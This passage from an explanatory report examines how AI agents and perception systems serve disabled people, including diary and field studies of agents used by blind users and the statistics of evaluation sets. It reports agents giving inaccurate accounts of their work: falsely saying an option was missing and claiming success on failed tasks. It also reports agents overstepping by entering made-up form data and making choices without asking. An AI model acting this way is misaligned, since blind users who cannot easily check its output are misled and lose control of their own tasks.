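The result is more relevant to shared control, where a person and an agent take turns on one task. Suppose an agent opens the margin dialog and leaves the user to enter the number. A sighted user can see the dialog and carry on, but a screen-reader user needs the keyboard focus to be in the right field, and an agent that loses track of the focus can't reliably put it there. Magnification creates a different problem. Many magnifiers follow the mouse pointer, so an agent that moves the pointer could pull the view away from what the user is reading. The agent itself can still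 capture the whole screen, so magnification need not limit what it sees.

Keyboard skill also matters if the agent is supposed to demonstrate a task to someone who wants to do it alone next time, because watching it click teaches a keyboard user very little. However, an agent can explain the key presses without performing them. AskEase, an addition to the NVDA screen reader described in *From Struggle to Success* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), gives step-by-step keyboard instructions and leaves the user to carry them out. In a trial, 12 screen-reader users completed more unfamiliar tasks with AskEase than with their usual search engines and AI assistants, and reported less effort and frustration.

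The drop matters most for simulated testing, in which an agent stands in for a disabled person to find faults in a product. Keyboard-only Claude typed about three and a half times as many characters as the blind participants and used about half as many shortcuts. It often typed commands to do things they did by exploring menus and folders. An agent that works this way can miss an obstacle that would stop a person, or fail where a person would succeed.

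Agents can now complete some tasks from a screen reader's output. The accessibility specialist Steenhout (2026) argues in *AI can operate a screen reader. What does that actually test?* that each success shows only that one agent completed one route with one setup. It does not show how much mental effort the route would take a person. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues say that simulations should not replace disabled participants.

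### The OLLA diary study

*Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) provides the better evidence on everyday help. The researchers built OLLA, a research prototype that lets screen-reader users give commands to an agent, follow its progress by sound and review its actions. The agent was not restricted to the keyboard. Eight blind people used OLLA on their own computers for three weeks, giving it 1,258 commands in 12 desktop programs, including Word, Excel, Zoom and Spotify.

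OLLA ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 during the diary study. The researchers later ran the same commands with four other models, giving each one screenshots and the accessibility tree. They counted an attempt as partly completed if the agent finished at least one necessary step but not the whole task.

| Model | Completed | Partly completed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.5% | 34.3% | 13.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.5% | 34.1% | 17.4% |
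| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 43.9% | 34.9% | 21.2% |
| UI-TARS 1.5 7B | 39.8% | 34.2% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 37.9% | 33.3% | 28.8% |

The gap between GPT-5 and Claude could be due to chance. The reported margin of error for GPT-5's rate is about three percentage points, but it was calculated as if every command were independent. The commands came from only eight people and included many repeats of the same tasks, so the true uncertainty is larger. The rates also cover only what participants chose to attempt, and some avoided sensitive tasks or gave up on kinds of task that had already failed.

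Partial completion can leave a blind user worse off than a failure that changes nothing. When GPT-5 completed only part of a task, it did 68 percent of the necessary steps on average before going wrong. The user then has to find out what changed in a document or settings page before finishing the task or undoing it.

The researchers also classified what went wrong. The shares below are of GPT-5's 597 unsuccessful attempts, and one attempt could have several faults. The examples come from the whole study.

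| Fault | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on a control that was not there | 24.6% | Looking for a document-protection button under the wrong tab |
| Not finding a control behind a menu or dialog | 21.4% | Stopping at the limit of Word's pop-up grid when asked for a 15-by-15 table |
| Following a familiar procedure that did not fit the screen | 17.1% | Going to the Review tab to add a comment when the button was under Home |
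| Choosing a common option instead of the requested one | 11.4% | Choosing Narrow margins instead of custom ones |
| Losing track of earlier steps | 10.2% | Making a new Excel sheet, then failing to return to the previous one |
| Failing to coordinate two programs | 7.4% | Copying a chart in Excel but not pasting it into Word |
| Getting a formula or other exact structure wrong | 5.9% | Leaving out part of a formula for an average |

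Some faults appeared after the agent had made progress. In about a fifth of GPT-5's partly completed attempts, it left out part of the user's request, for example by changing the font but not its size. In another 18 percent, it stopped too early, repeated itself or kept going needlessly. One agent made the new Excel sheet the user wanted and then kept making more.

Agents in both studies also sometimes skipped the last step, such as pressing Save after choosing PDF as the format, or Apply after changing a setting. Blind participants in A11y-CUA rarely moved on too early like this. They waited for the screen reader to finish speaking and repeated an action to confirm that it had worked, a routine the researchers call "verify-before-commit".

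### How old the models are

Most of the models in these studies date from 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is newer than the version A11y-CUA tested, but the studies do not include the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably complete more of the tasks.

The closest result for a newer model comes from *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (Patapati, 2026). Its test, NeXUI, requires an agent to explain each step in words that make sense without the screen and, in some tasks, to stop before an important action. Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 11 of 25 tasks, and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 10.

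Those scores probably understate what the models can do. The models received text but no screenshots, and the test accepts only one route through each task, so an agent can fail by taking a different route that works. Patapati's approach is still useful because it scores explanation separately from success. A more capable model may set the margin correctly every time and still give the user too little explanation of what it did.

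### When the agent's report is false

In one attempt with OLLA, a participant asked for a custom margin in Word. The agent didn't find the setting and told the participant that no matching option existed. Word shows the custom settings only after someone opens the menu and then a dialog box, so the agent may have treated a control that wasn't yet on the screen as missing from Word.

A sighted user could disprove this false report in seconds by opening the Margins menu. A blind user would have to go through Word's controls one at a time, and failing to find the option wouldn't tell them whether it existed. Chen and colleagues note that screen-reader users are often unsure whether something is missing, inaccessible or simply hard to reach. The false report therefore sounds plausible, and someone who believes it may give up on a feature they could have used.

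A false report of success may be worse, because the user has no reason to look further. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave four blind or low-vision people an open-source agent for a week. It reported completing 484 tasks, but the researchers judged that it had completed only 189 (39 percent) correctly.

That standard was strict. In 182 of the other 295 tasks, the agent had made a choice that belonged to the user. When asked for the cheapest sparkling water, for example, it picked one of several flavours at the same price without mentioning the others. The remaining 113 tasks, or 23 percent of the supposed successes, were plain failures. In interviews about a sample of the tasks, in 95 percent of the cases where the agent failed to ask, participants had not realised there was a choice.

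The same interviews show why people might accept some errors. All four participants said the agent made computer use more accessible and efficient. They completed 40 percent of the sample tasks with the agent and 25 percent with a screen reader alone. Their average time was 42 seconds with the agent and 217 seconds with the screen reader alone.

Whether the agent saves time overall depends on how long the user takes to check its work. Suppose a user checks every task and uses a screen reader to redo the 23 percent that fail. Redoing them adds an average of about 50 seconds per task. With a one-minute check, the total is about 150 seconds, well below the 217 seconds a task takes without the agent. If the check takes more than about two minutes, the user would be quicker without the agent. A sighted person may be able to check the work at a glance, so the same agent with the same error rate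 can save them far more time.

Checking can also take away some of a blind person's independence if they have to ask someone else to look. SmarterArticles' *When Help Makes Things Up* (2026) quotes two participants in research by the American Foundation for the Blind who had used AI to read documents. One got instructions to chew tablets when the product was a skin medicine. The other got wrong information about tax forms that would have led to serious mistakes if a person had not checked it. The first error was absurd enough to notice, but a wrong number in a tax form usually doesn't stand out. These tools described documents and did not operate a computer.

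### Experiences with released agents and browsers

OLLA and the agent in Peng's field study were research tools. The evidence on released products is more limited and comes mostly from sessions that researchers arranged.

Peng and colleagues compared OpenAI's Operator with Morae, their own prototype, which pauses when the user has a choice to make. Ten blind or low-vision people tried nine tasks with each agent. They completed 3.9 on average with Operator and 5.5 with Morae, and all ten preferred Morae. Operator ran in a browser on a remote computer and sent back screenshots. Participants' screen readers couldn't read the remote page, so participants had to trust the agent's report or find another way to check it.

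An agent that works in the user's own browser can avoid this problem. AppleVis, a website for blind and low-vision users of Apple products, tried one called CoBrowse AI in a public test in 2025. The agent works only on websites whose developers have installed it, which also limits what it can do.

Shopping is a hard test because so much depends on pictures. In *Toward Independent Online Shopping of the Visually Impaired Through Voice-based Computer-Using Agent*, Shin, Oh and colleagues (2026) asked 12 Korean adults who were blind or had very little sight to shop by voice on Naver Shopping with Operator. A researcher typed what they said, so speech recognition errors could not affect the result.

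The participants used the agent for things a screen reader can't tell them, such as which colours go together and what a garment looks like. All 12 asked for popular products and summaries of reviews. They could comfortably compare only three spoken options at once. They also asked the agent to repeat their selection before putting anything in the cart, because speech leaves no record to check. Their main fear was that the agent would describe a product wrongly and they would have no way to tell.

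The study shows what these shoppers wanted but does not measure how often Operator was right. Shin and colleagues also excluded people born with a visual impairment. No participant made an actual payment, the step where a mistake would cost the most.

*"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies* describes a clearer failure, which Colazzo and Anzillotti observed at the end of May 2026. A 31-year-old computer engineer with very limited sight in one eye and none in the other used his voice to operate Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent. When he asked it to fill in a form on a public administration website, it entered made-up information without asking him. On a shopping site, it chose a product option without telling him there was a choice.

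Comet also gave no sound while it worked. The expert knew it was still running only because he could just make out a coloured animation around the page, which a totally blind person would have missed. He still liked how naturally he could talk to it and expected such browsers to become important for accessibility. His session shows that a product on the market could invent information without warning the user, though one session can't show how often Comet does so.

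Sometimes the user can't get as far as giving an instruction. iAccessibility's *Accessibility Review of OpenAI's New Atlas Browser on Mac*, written by a screen-reader user when the browser was new in late 2025, describes unlabelled buttons on the setup screens and beside the "Agent Mode" option. When the reviewer typed an email in Gmail, the screen reader gave no feedback, which made writing messages impossible. The reviewer liked the browser's suggestions, such as summarising unread emails, and offered to help OpenAI test later versions. Missing labels are an old and well-understood fault, and OpenAI could fix them without improving its AI model.

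Websites can also block agents. In a post on AppleVis, one person said they had hoped to order groceries from Amazon through ChatGPT's agent, but it did not work. They blamed Amazon's reluctance to let outside systems take part in its business. Retailers may have commercial reasons for blocking agents, but doing so also removes a way to shop for people who struggle with their websites.

### What accessible oversight requires

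More accurate agents would reduce these problems, but people would still need to know what an agent is doing and be able to stop it. The studies suggest several ways to let people do both without sight.

The agent should report its progress as it works. Morae plays different sounds when it clicks, types, finishes an action or needs an answer. Its users rated their awareness of its actions at 6.2 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for Operator. Short sounds also interfere less with a screen reader's speech than continuous spoken commentary would. They don't help a deaf-blind person such as Haben Girma, so the agent should also provide its status as text that a screen reader can send to a braille display.

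The agent should stop and ask the user before a step that is hard to reverse, such as paying, deleting or sending. One OLLA participant said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." The question has to include enough detail for the user to decide. If Comet had asked only whether to submit the form, its user could have approved the invented information without knowing it was there. Reading the entries aloud would have exposed it. Shin and colleagues recommend that a shopping agent restate what the customer has selected, and give the name, price and rating before other details.

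It is difficult for an agent to decide when to pause and ask the user. In tests on 256 tasks, Morae caught about 70 percent of the points where it should have paused, compared with 59 percent for Operator, but about 40 percent of Morae's pauses were unnecessary or came at the wrong moment. Morae did better than Operator on tasks that needed a pause and worse on tasks that did not, so its overall success rate was only two points higher. Morae's users also spent an average of 129 seconds on a task, compared with 87 for Operator's users.

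People spent some of that extra time on choices they wanted to make. One participant was happy to let an agent work alone but thought others would want more pauses, and suggested letting each person choose. That makes sense for matters of taste, such as the flavour of a drink, but an agent should by default ask for approval before it makes a payment or deletes something, because the user may be unable to undo it.

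When a step can be reversed, letting the user undo it is often less tiresome than asking them to confirm it first. Peng and colleagues suggest that an agent announce a change, such as added page numbers, and offer to keep or undo it. The offer should cover the whole task. If an agent makes ten changes and the program's undo command reverses one at a time, a blind user has to work out how many times to use it. An agent that stops partway should be able to return the document to its original state.

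The user also needs a way to check the result without relying on the agent's report. Morae can use a second AI model to inspect the screen, which may catch some errors, but that model can be wrong too. A better check for the margin would be to take the user to the field in Word that contains the new number, so their own screen reader can read it.

That requires the agent to put the keyboard focus in a known place when it hands back control, and to say where it is. After changing a margin, it might return the user to the paragraph they were editing and name the document. If a problem stopped it, it should leave the focus on the control that caused the problem. In A11y-CUA, the focus often moved when blind participants switched between programs without an agent, and they had to work out where they were before continuing. Chen and colleagues designed AskEase to avoid unnecessary changes of focus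 and window for the same reason, and let users close its dialog with the familiar Escape key.

Stopping the agent should be just as easy. A keyboard shortcut that works from any program would suit most screen-reader users, but someone who controls a computer by voice or with a single switch may need another method. They might see the agent about to make a mistake and be unable to reach the stop button in time. The studies here concentrate on blind and low-vision people, so they offer little evidence about how well agents serve people who use voice or switch control.

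Common standards could spare people from learning a different method for every agent. Accessibility.build reports that the W3C's discussion paper proposes a working group on agents but does not set out rules for consent or for handing control back to the user.

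## Why does ordinary testing miss these users?

Apple's researchers found that their software cut off people who stutter far more often than other users, but an average across all users could have hidden the gap. If one user in a hundred had a moderate or severe stutter, the software would have cut off 3.2 percent of all commands, compared with 3 percent for the general public, a difference too small to prompt an engineer to look further.

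### Averages hide small groups

Suppose wheelchair users make up 0.5 percent of the pedestrians in a test of a driverless car's detector. The detector misses 30 percent of them and 2 percent of everyone else. The overall miss rate is then:

0.005 × 30% + 0.995 × 2% = 2.14%

If the detector found wheelchair users as reliably as other people, it would miss 2 percent of all pedestrians, or 200 in a test with 10,000. Its lower reliability for wheelchair users adds 14 misses, and chance alone often changes the total by that much.

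Now suppose the engineers build two new versions and keep the one with the lower overall miss rate.

| Detector | Miss rate, wheelchair users | Miss rate, others | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 2% | 2.14% |
| Version A | 40% | 1.8% | 1.99% |
| Version B | 2% | 2% | 2.00% |

Version A beats version B by a hundredth of a percentage point, but it would miss 20 of the 50 wheelchair users in the test, while version B would miss one.

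Training has the same weakness, because engineers usually adjust a model to minimize its average error. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) calls the result representation disparity, meaning a low error overall but a high error for a group that contributes few examples. In the simple model that *Feature Normalization under Finite Training Budgets* (2026) analyses, rescaling a rare feature to give it more influence makes the model learn from it faster but also makes what it learns noisier.

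Disaggregated results, with a separate score for each group, would expose the gap in the table, but each score would still be an average that can hide differences within the group. *Passable for Whom?* (2026) uses a survey in which 135 people looked at street images of pavement barriers and answered whether they could get past with their own mobility aid. At least 80 percent of the people using the same aid gave the same answer in only 36 of 260 combinations of image and aid. A system tuned to the typical manual-wheelchair user would therefore often be wrong about other manual-wheelchair users.

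### A wheelchair at night in the rain

Conditions that are each fairly common rarely occur together. *nuScenes* (2019) describes a widely used collection of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. Rain appears in 19.4 percent of them and night in 11.6 percent. If the two are independent, about 2.3 percent show a rainy night. With wheelchair users at 0.5 percent of pedestrians, about one pedestrian in 8,900 would be a wheelchair user on a rainy night, and a test would need almost 900,000 pedestrians to include a hundred such cases.

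Real collections contain even fewer. The companion image set, nuImages, has 35 wheelchair labels. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports about 165,600 labelled people in nuImages, or about 4,700 for every wheelchair. If nuImages has the same mix of weather and darkness as nuScenes, we would expect fewer than one of the 35 wheelchair labels to come from a rainy night.

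A system that works well in clear conditions may not work well in poor visibility. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) tested image classifiers on 467 photographs of different kinds of wheelchair. The standard image networks did well on clean photographs but worse when the researchers blurred them heavily. Testing only on clean photographs would have missed this drop, though artificial blur is only a rough substitute for rain on a lens.

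An overall score is also a poor guide to how a model handles unusual combinations. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 models that link images to text. In one test, the models had to tell city cars from country cars in composite pictures, some of which put the car in the wrong setting, such as a pickup truck on an urban street beside a traffic light. Each model's score was its accuracy on the combination it handled worst. Three models with 83.0, 83.1 and 85.0 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, scored 31.2, 86.4 and 73.6 percent on this test. A buyer who compared only the ImageNet scores could easily have picked the model that scored 31.2 percent, though a test on pictures of cars is not direct evidence of how these models handle disabled pedestrians.

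### Missing labels

Nobody can calculate a miss rate for wheelchair users if the test data doesn't identify them. nuScenes labels wheelchairs and personal mobility devices, but its official detection contest excludes both from scoring, so a detector could miss every one of them without losing points.

Other researchers then adopt the contest's categories so that their results are comparable. *DrivIng* (2026), which presents a newer driving dataset, converted its 12 categories to the nuScenes scheme, merging "Pedestrian" and "OtherPedestrian" into a single class of adult pedestrians. The researchers also dropped animals from the test because there were too few examples. These steps make sense for comparing detectors fairly, but they remove the uncommon cases from the score.

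The categories could have been different. For *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018), annotators recorded whether each rider used a bicycle, buggy, motorbike, scooter, tricycle or wheelchair.

Ahmed and colleagues note that existing datasets record the presence of a wheelchair but not its type or how the person propels it. According to *Text to Blind Motion* (2024), no earlier collection of three-dimensional human movement data included disabled people. Developers use such collections to build models that predict where pedestrians will go, so a car could recognise a blind pedestrian and still base its prediction entirely on the way sighted people walk.

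### Recordings that look like mistakes

Engineers usually remove faulty data before training or testing a model, often for good reason. The survey behind *Passable for Whom?* attracted 5,239 fraudulent sign-ups, which would have swamped the real answers.

Data from an unusual user can look like an error. Suppose a company discards every recording on which its speech recogniser gets more than half the words wrong, because it assumes the human transcript is bad. All eight commercial systems that Alsayegh and Masood tested got more than half the words wrong on average for severely dysarthric speech, so this rule would discard much of that speech. The company's next test would then include fewer of the people who had the most trouble, so it would show a lower error rate.

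In *We Count*, Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, lists this removal of supposed "noise" among the sources of discrimination in AI. Hashimoto and colleagues, who identify the same conflict from the engineering side, note that false records planted by an attacker can closely resemble a minority group with a high error rate. They leave open whether any method can resist the attacker and still protect the minority.

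Labelling and data collection can also exclude people. EuroCity's annotators marked a person as a region to ignore if the figure was under 20 pixels or they were unsure what it was. Cohn and colleagues excluded four people with severe impairment from their dementia study. Both decisions made the results easier to interpret but removed some of the hardest cases.

### Testers who are not disabled

A team can stage rare situations, but the result depends on who performs them. Liu and colleagues filmed their mobility-aid dataset in a single day with three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes. The performers were graduate students who swapped aids during the sessions, and none of them used one in daily life. Actors can show a camera what an occupied wheelchair looks like, but they are less likely to reproduce the habits of someone who has used the same chair for ten years, and they won't perform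 a way of moving that neither they nor the researchers have seen.

A dataset's settings can be as unrepresentative as the people in it. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes an older collection of more than 17,000 images of people with mobility aids. The images were all taken indoors, in places such as hospitals, so they don't show street conditions like parked vans, curb ramps or rain.

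A test can involve disabled people and still miss the problem. Starship had worked with British disability organisations before its robots stopped on ramps in Pittsburgh. A trial with a wheelchair user can miss this fault if it takes place at a different crossing or measures only whether the robot avoids touching anyone.

### Counting the wrong event

Scoring each group separately doesn't reveal a failure that the metric leaves out. For example, collision rates don't count the times a robot blocks a ramp, and word error rates don't count the times a voice system cuts a speaker off before they finish a command.

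Developers tend to measure whether a system did what they built it to do, such as deliver a meal or submit a form. A task-completion rate counts a form as finished even if a blind user had no way of knowing what the agent typed into it. The system may also have no sensor or record that registers when it obstructs people or takes control away from them.

### People who give up disappear from the data

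Companies also learn from records of how people use their products. These records contain less and less about the people a product fails, because those people stop using it.

In Hashimoto and colleagues' model, the number of users in each group next month equals the number this month multiplied by the share who stay, plus newcomers. The share who stay falls as errors rise.

Suppose a voice service gains 10,000 new users every month, 100 of whom have atypical speech. Each month it fails 30 percent of its users with atypical speech and 2 percent of everyone else, and the people it fails leave. People with atypical speech would fall from 1 percent of users at the start to 0.3 percent after a year, and eventually to less than 0.07 percent. The average failure rate would meanwhile fall from 2.28 to 2.02 percent, although the service had not improved for anybody. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in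 Dynamical Systems* (2019) makes the general point that overall accuracy can rise because the badly served group is shrinking.

Retraining a model on data from the users who remain makes the problem worse. In one simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, two groups began at equal size, and the model was about equally accurate for both. Random variation gave one group slightly fewer examples. The retrained model was then more accurate for the other group, more of the disadvantaged group left, and after 500 rounds the data contained almost none of them. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) derives conditions under which this loop keeps reinforcing itself.

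The researchers also collected 1,000 responses from people who copied out tweets with the help of an autocomplete program, some in African-American English and others in standard American English. Participants said how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using the program, and the researchers used the answers to simulate what would happen over time. They compared ordinary training with a method that gives extra weight to the examples a model handles worst, without knowing who belongs to which group. For the African-American English tweets, this method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of participants willing to keep using the program from 70 to 85 percent.

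None of this research followed disabled people as they stopped using a real product. The diary study of the OLLA agent comes closer, because some of its blind participants stopped trying the kinds of tasks that had already failed. In Apple's survey, some people who stutter had switched to typing.

Pedestrians can't opt out of encounters with delivery robots on a street, but they can take a different route. *Disability, Bias, and AI* (Whittaker, Alper and colleagues, 2019) stresses that people who don't use a technology include those it has expelled or excluded as well as those who reject it. Testers can't tell from a log of encounters whether wheelchair users pass the robots easily on a street or have learned to avoid it.

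### The woman who moves her wheelchair backwards

The usual proposal for closing all these gaps is to collect more data. Treviranus's best-known argument against relying on more data comes from a test involving a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet.

Her fullest account is in This is HCD's *The Human Starburst* (2026), a podcast interview. Canadian transport officials had asked her centre to test models that decide whether an automated vehicle should proceed, stop or turn at an intersection. She gave them a recording of her friend crossing. Every model chose to proceed, which would have run her friend over. The developers told her they only needed more data about people in wheelchairs at intersections, and some of them deliberately added a disproportionate amount. When she tested the models again, they made the same choice with greater confidence, because people in wheelchairs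 moved forward in the new data.

Treviranus says others have often retold the story inaccurately, and the versions do differ:

| Account | Date of the test | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Trewin and colleagues, 2019 | None given | A workshop participant described such a friend in October 2018; no test |
| Treviranus, *We Count* | 2015 | Several models; same choice after more data, with greater confidence |
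| Moura, 2022 | None given | One model, which did not recognise the friend as a person |
| This is HCD, 2026 | 2013 | Several models; same choice after more data, with greater confidence |

Treviranus co-wrote *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, Basson and colleagues, 2019), which doesn't name the workshop participant. *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles* (Moura, 2022), a brief for the Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund, cites a post that Treviranus published in October 2018.

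The discrepancy over dates is minor in a story told from memory. Moura's change matters more, because it presents a wrong prediction as a failure to detect. In Treviranus's own accounts, the models relied on what they had learned about people in wheelchairs. They apparently recognised the wheelchair but predicted the wrong direction, so a better detector would not have helped.

A calculation shows how more data could have this effect. Suppose a program estimates the chance that a wheelchair user will move the way they are facing, using a standard rule that starts at 50 percent. After it observes ten users who all move that way, its estimate is 92 percent, and after 1,000 it is 99.9 percent. Both estimates may be reasonable for wheelchair users in general, but a cautious car might slow down at 92 percent and not at 99.9 percent.

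One informal test can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. If several models would each have driven into this woman, then wheelchair data of that kind did not prevent those failures. In her accounts, Treviranus does not say how many models were tested, who developed them or what their confidence scores were. No car was moving, so the collision is inferred from the models' decisions. She also does not mention training data that showed people moving backwards, so such data might have worked. The models are more than ten years old. Treviranus says developers still haven't solved the problem, but she does not describe a repeat of the test on a current car.

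### When more data helps

Treviranus also argues that disabled people don't form a cluster that a model could learn, because all they have in common statistically is their distance from the average. Since 1979 she has been asking people what they need to thrive. When she plots the answers, about 80 percent of the needs sit close together in the middle, and the other 20 percent are scattered far apart around the edges, where disabled people tend to be. If she is right, even proportional representation would fail, because the system would still follow the majority.

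Her collection of answers is informal, but other evidence supports the premise that disabled people vary widely. In *Passable for Whom?*, 30 to 60 percent of people reacted to features such as narrow pavements in the opposite way from their group. *Outlier bias*, a conference abstract on software that identifies curb ramps, uses the term in its title for errors that follow no group pattern. Research on bias mostly overlooks these errors because it focuses on systematic ones.

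Her conclusion goes further than the evidence. Modern models can learn many separate patterns if they have examples and a visible cue to tell the patterns apart. Mohr's detector did this with wheelchair users. Sarridis and colleagues found that models trained on more data tended to do better on their worst combination of car and setting, but larger models did not. Models trained on a carefully filtered dataset of roughly two billion images averaged 78.7 percent on that measure, compared with 54.1 percent for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size.

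Adding training data from some sources can lower a model's performance on particular groups, as Rolf, Packer and colleagues showed in *Striving for data-model efficiency* (2022). In *When More is Less* (2023), adding an outside dataset lowered accuracy for the worst-served group in 43 percent of the tasks tested. That share rose to 51 percent when the researchers held the total amount of data constant, so some of the benefit in the other tasks had come from having more data.

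*The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) describes one hospital where a model's accuracy differed by 33 percentage points between its best-served and worst-served groups. Adding data from three other hospitals, selected by the researchers' own rule, cut the gap to 5 points, while adding a plain mixture of sources widened it to 41.

A larger share of examples from a group doesn't always help that group either. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) proposes that it helps when the model already represents the group as distinct from others. If that is right, extra recordings might help wheelchair users, whose chairs are easy to see, more than they help people whose difference shows only in how they move.

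Recordings of people moving backwards would help a car predict the movements of Treviranus's friend, but they are hard to find. A design change might work sooner. If the car measured which way she had moved over the previous second and slowed down when this contradicted its prediction, it would not need training examples of people like her. Treviranus herself proposes removing many of the most typical examples from the training data so that the rest have more influence on the model. She calls this the "lawnmower of justice", describes it as a very early model, and gives no error rates for it.

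### Missing data, design, money and law

Lack of data is a good explanation for some of the failures in earlier sections. It accounts for much of the trouble detectors had with wheelchairs, and using recordings of people who stutter halved the error rate of Apple's speech recogniser.

The robot on the ramp in Pittsburgh was the result of a design choice, not a lack of training data. More pictures of wheelchair users would not have moved the waiting point on Starship's map. More data also would not have labelled the buttons in OpenAI's browser or added a sound to Perplexity's browser so that blind users knew it was working. The people who chose these designs could have chosen differently without any advance in AI.

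Some people are harder for a system to recognise than others. Mohr's detector often mislabelled cane users even after training on examples of them, and slurred speech carries less of the information that a recogniser needs. Moura goes too far in denying this and attributing pedestrian-detection failures in general to developers' decisions. But developers do decide how much effort to spend on a hard case and whether to release a product before they have solved it.

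Commercial incentives affect those decisions. Treviranus points to a popular business reading of the 80/20 rule, under which companies should ignore the difficult 20 percent of cases that take 80 percent of the effort. Whittaker and colleagues describe a related pattern, the "assistive pretext", in which disability helps a technology attract its first funding and developers later abandon disabled people for larger markets. But a robotaxi company also has a strong commercial reason to avoid hitting a wheelchair user, because it could lose its permits after one death. It has much less reason to avoid blocking a ramp, which has no consequences for the company unless somebody films it. Companies rarely reveal how they set priorities, so the evidence for commercial motives is mostly indirect.

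Whittaker and colleagues credit the Americans with Disabilities Act and similar laws with pushing technology companies to make their products more accessible. That pressure is weaker where companies don't have to report near misses, as with driverless cars in California in 2024.

These explanations complement each other. Missing data and poor design explain how the failures arise, but not why a company would leave a known fault in place, as when a developer tells Treviranus to "come back when our models are more mature". Money and weak legal pressure are more plausible reasons for that, though a developer may also sincerely believe that the next round of data will solve the problem.

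### The "edge case" defence

Developers reply that they can't test for what they haven't imagined. After two delivery robots crashed into Chicago bus shelters in March 2026, Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, compared the crashes to self-driving cars' "edge cases", situations that developers and simulators haven't yet modelled. "There are millions of things that can go wrong and will go wrong," he said in a story reposted by GRASP Lab.

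The bus shelters are a fair example. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said that three sensors on the company's robot had failed at once, although each was meant to catch the others' mistakes. Kumar suspected that the causes were the light and the glass, which is harder to detect when rain has washed it clean. Few testers would have thought to compare clean and dirty shelters. Serve then changed its software to slow the robots near shelters. Unlike a lesson learned by one human driver, such an update can reach a whole fleet.

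The defence that some cases are too rare or unexpected to test for works less well for disabled pedestrians. If wheelchair users made up 0.5 percent of passers-by, a robot that passes 1,000 people a day would meet five of them daily. Pittsburgh officials had worried about wheelchair users and blind people before the first robot arrived. Moura objects to calling disabled people "edge cases" because the label makes a decision to deal with them later look like a fact about how unusual they are. The term fits someone who travels backwards better, but even that case had come up by 2018 at a workshop that included AI researchers from industry.

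To learn from deployment, the company also has to find out that something went wrong. It will probably hear about a robot that smashes through a shelter, because the crash leaves broken glass and a viral video. But when a robot makes a wheelchair user turn back, it may record only an uneventful wait at a crossing, and the company could run it for years without learning anything from that encounter.

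The company gains experience and the customer gets a meal, but people on the pavement bear the risk without having agreed to it. Josh Robertson, the Chicago resident behind the petition, said his first reaction to the crashes was relief that nobody had been hurt. Moura argues that prevention matters most with driverless cars, because a pedestrian can't appeal against a decision that a car makes in a fraction of a second.

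Delaying deployment can also harm people. If Waymo's cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, holding them back until they can handle every rare case would leave more people, probably including wheelchair users, exposed to human drivers. Blind riders would also wait longer for a car with no driver to refuse their guide dog. The case for deploying first and learning from problems in use is weaker for delivery robots, whose safety benefit is less certain. It is weakest for hazards people have already pointed out, since a company can test for those before deployment.

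## How can evaluation sets represent disabled people accurately?

An evaluation set is the fixed collection of examples or tasks on which engineers score a system. Engineers can use it to measure how often a detector misses wheelchair users only if it contains enough labeled examples of them, and those examples show how wheelchair users really look and move. The number of examples needed can be calculated with simple arithmetic, but realistic examples are harder to get. Developers have four main sources: recordings by disabled people, actors, simulation, and AI models that imitate disabled users.

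### How many examples a test needs

Suppose a detector misses about 30 percent of wheelchair users, and engineers want to measure that rate to within 5 percentage points, with the usual 95 percent confidence. The number of wheelchair users they need is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

where p is the miss rate and m is the margin of error. That gives 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.0025, or about 323. If wheelchair users make up 0.5 percent of pedestrians, a random sample has to include about 64,600 people to contain that many.

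| Margin of error | Wheelchair users needed | Pedestrians in a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 81 | 16,200 |
| 5 points | 323 | 64,600 |
| 2 points | 2,017 | 403,400 |

Engineers can avoid most of this work by oversampling, which means including more members of a small group than a random sample would. A set with 323 wheelchair users and 1,000 other pedestrians measures the miss rate for wheelchair users as precisely as the random sample of 64,600.

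But oversampling distorts the overall score. With the miss rates used earlier, 30 percent for wheelchair users and 2 percent for everyone else, the overall rate would be 8.8 percent on this set but 2.14 percent on a real street. Engineers correct this by weighting each group's score by its share of the real population, which isn't necessary when scores are reported separately for each group.

Small tests that find no failures are easy to over-interpret. If a fault affects 15 percent of users, the chance that 20 users all escape it is 0.85^20, or about 4 percent. Testing 20 people without a failure therefore can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 15 percent. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate this limit: after n trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Showing that a failure affects fewer than 1 percent of users takes about 300 trials without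 a failure.

Small tests are better at finding common faults than rare ones. A test with eight blind or low-vision participants, the number in A11y-CUA, has a 94 percent chance of including at least one person affected by a fault that affects 30 percent of such users. For a fault that affects 5 percent, the chance is 34 percent.

### Counting people instead of recordings

The formula assumes that every example is independent, but recordings of the same person resemble each other. If each person contributes k recordings, and the results of any two of them have a correlation of r, the effective number of examples is

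effective n = total recordings / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

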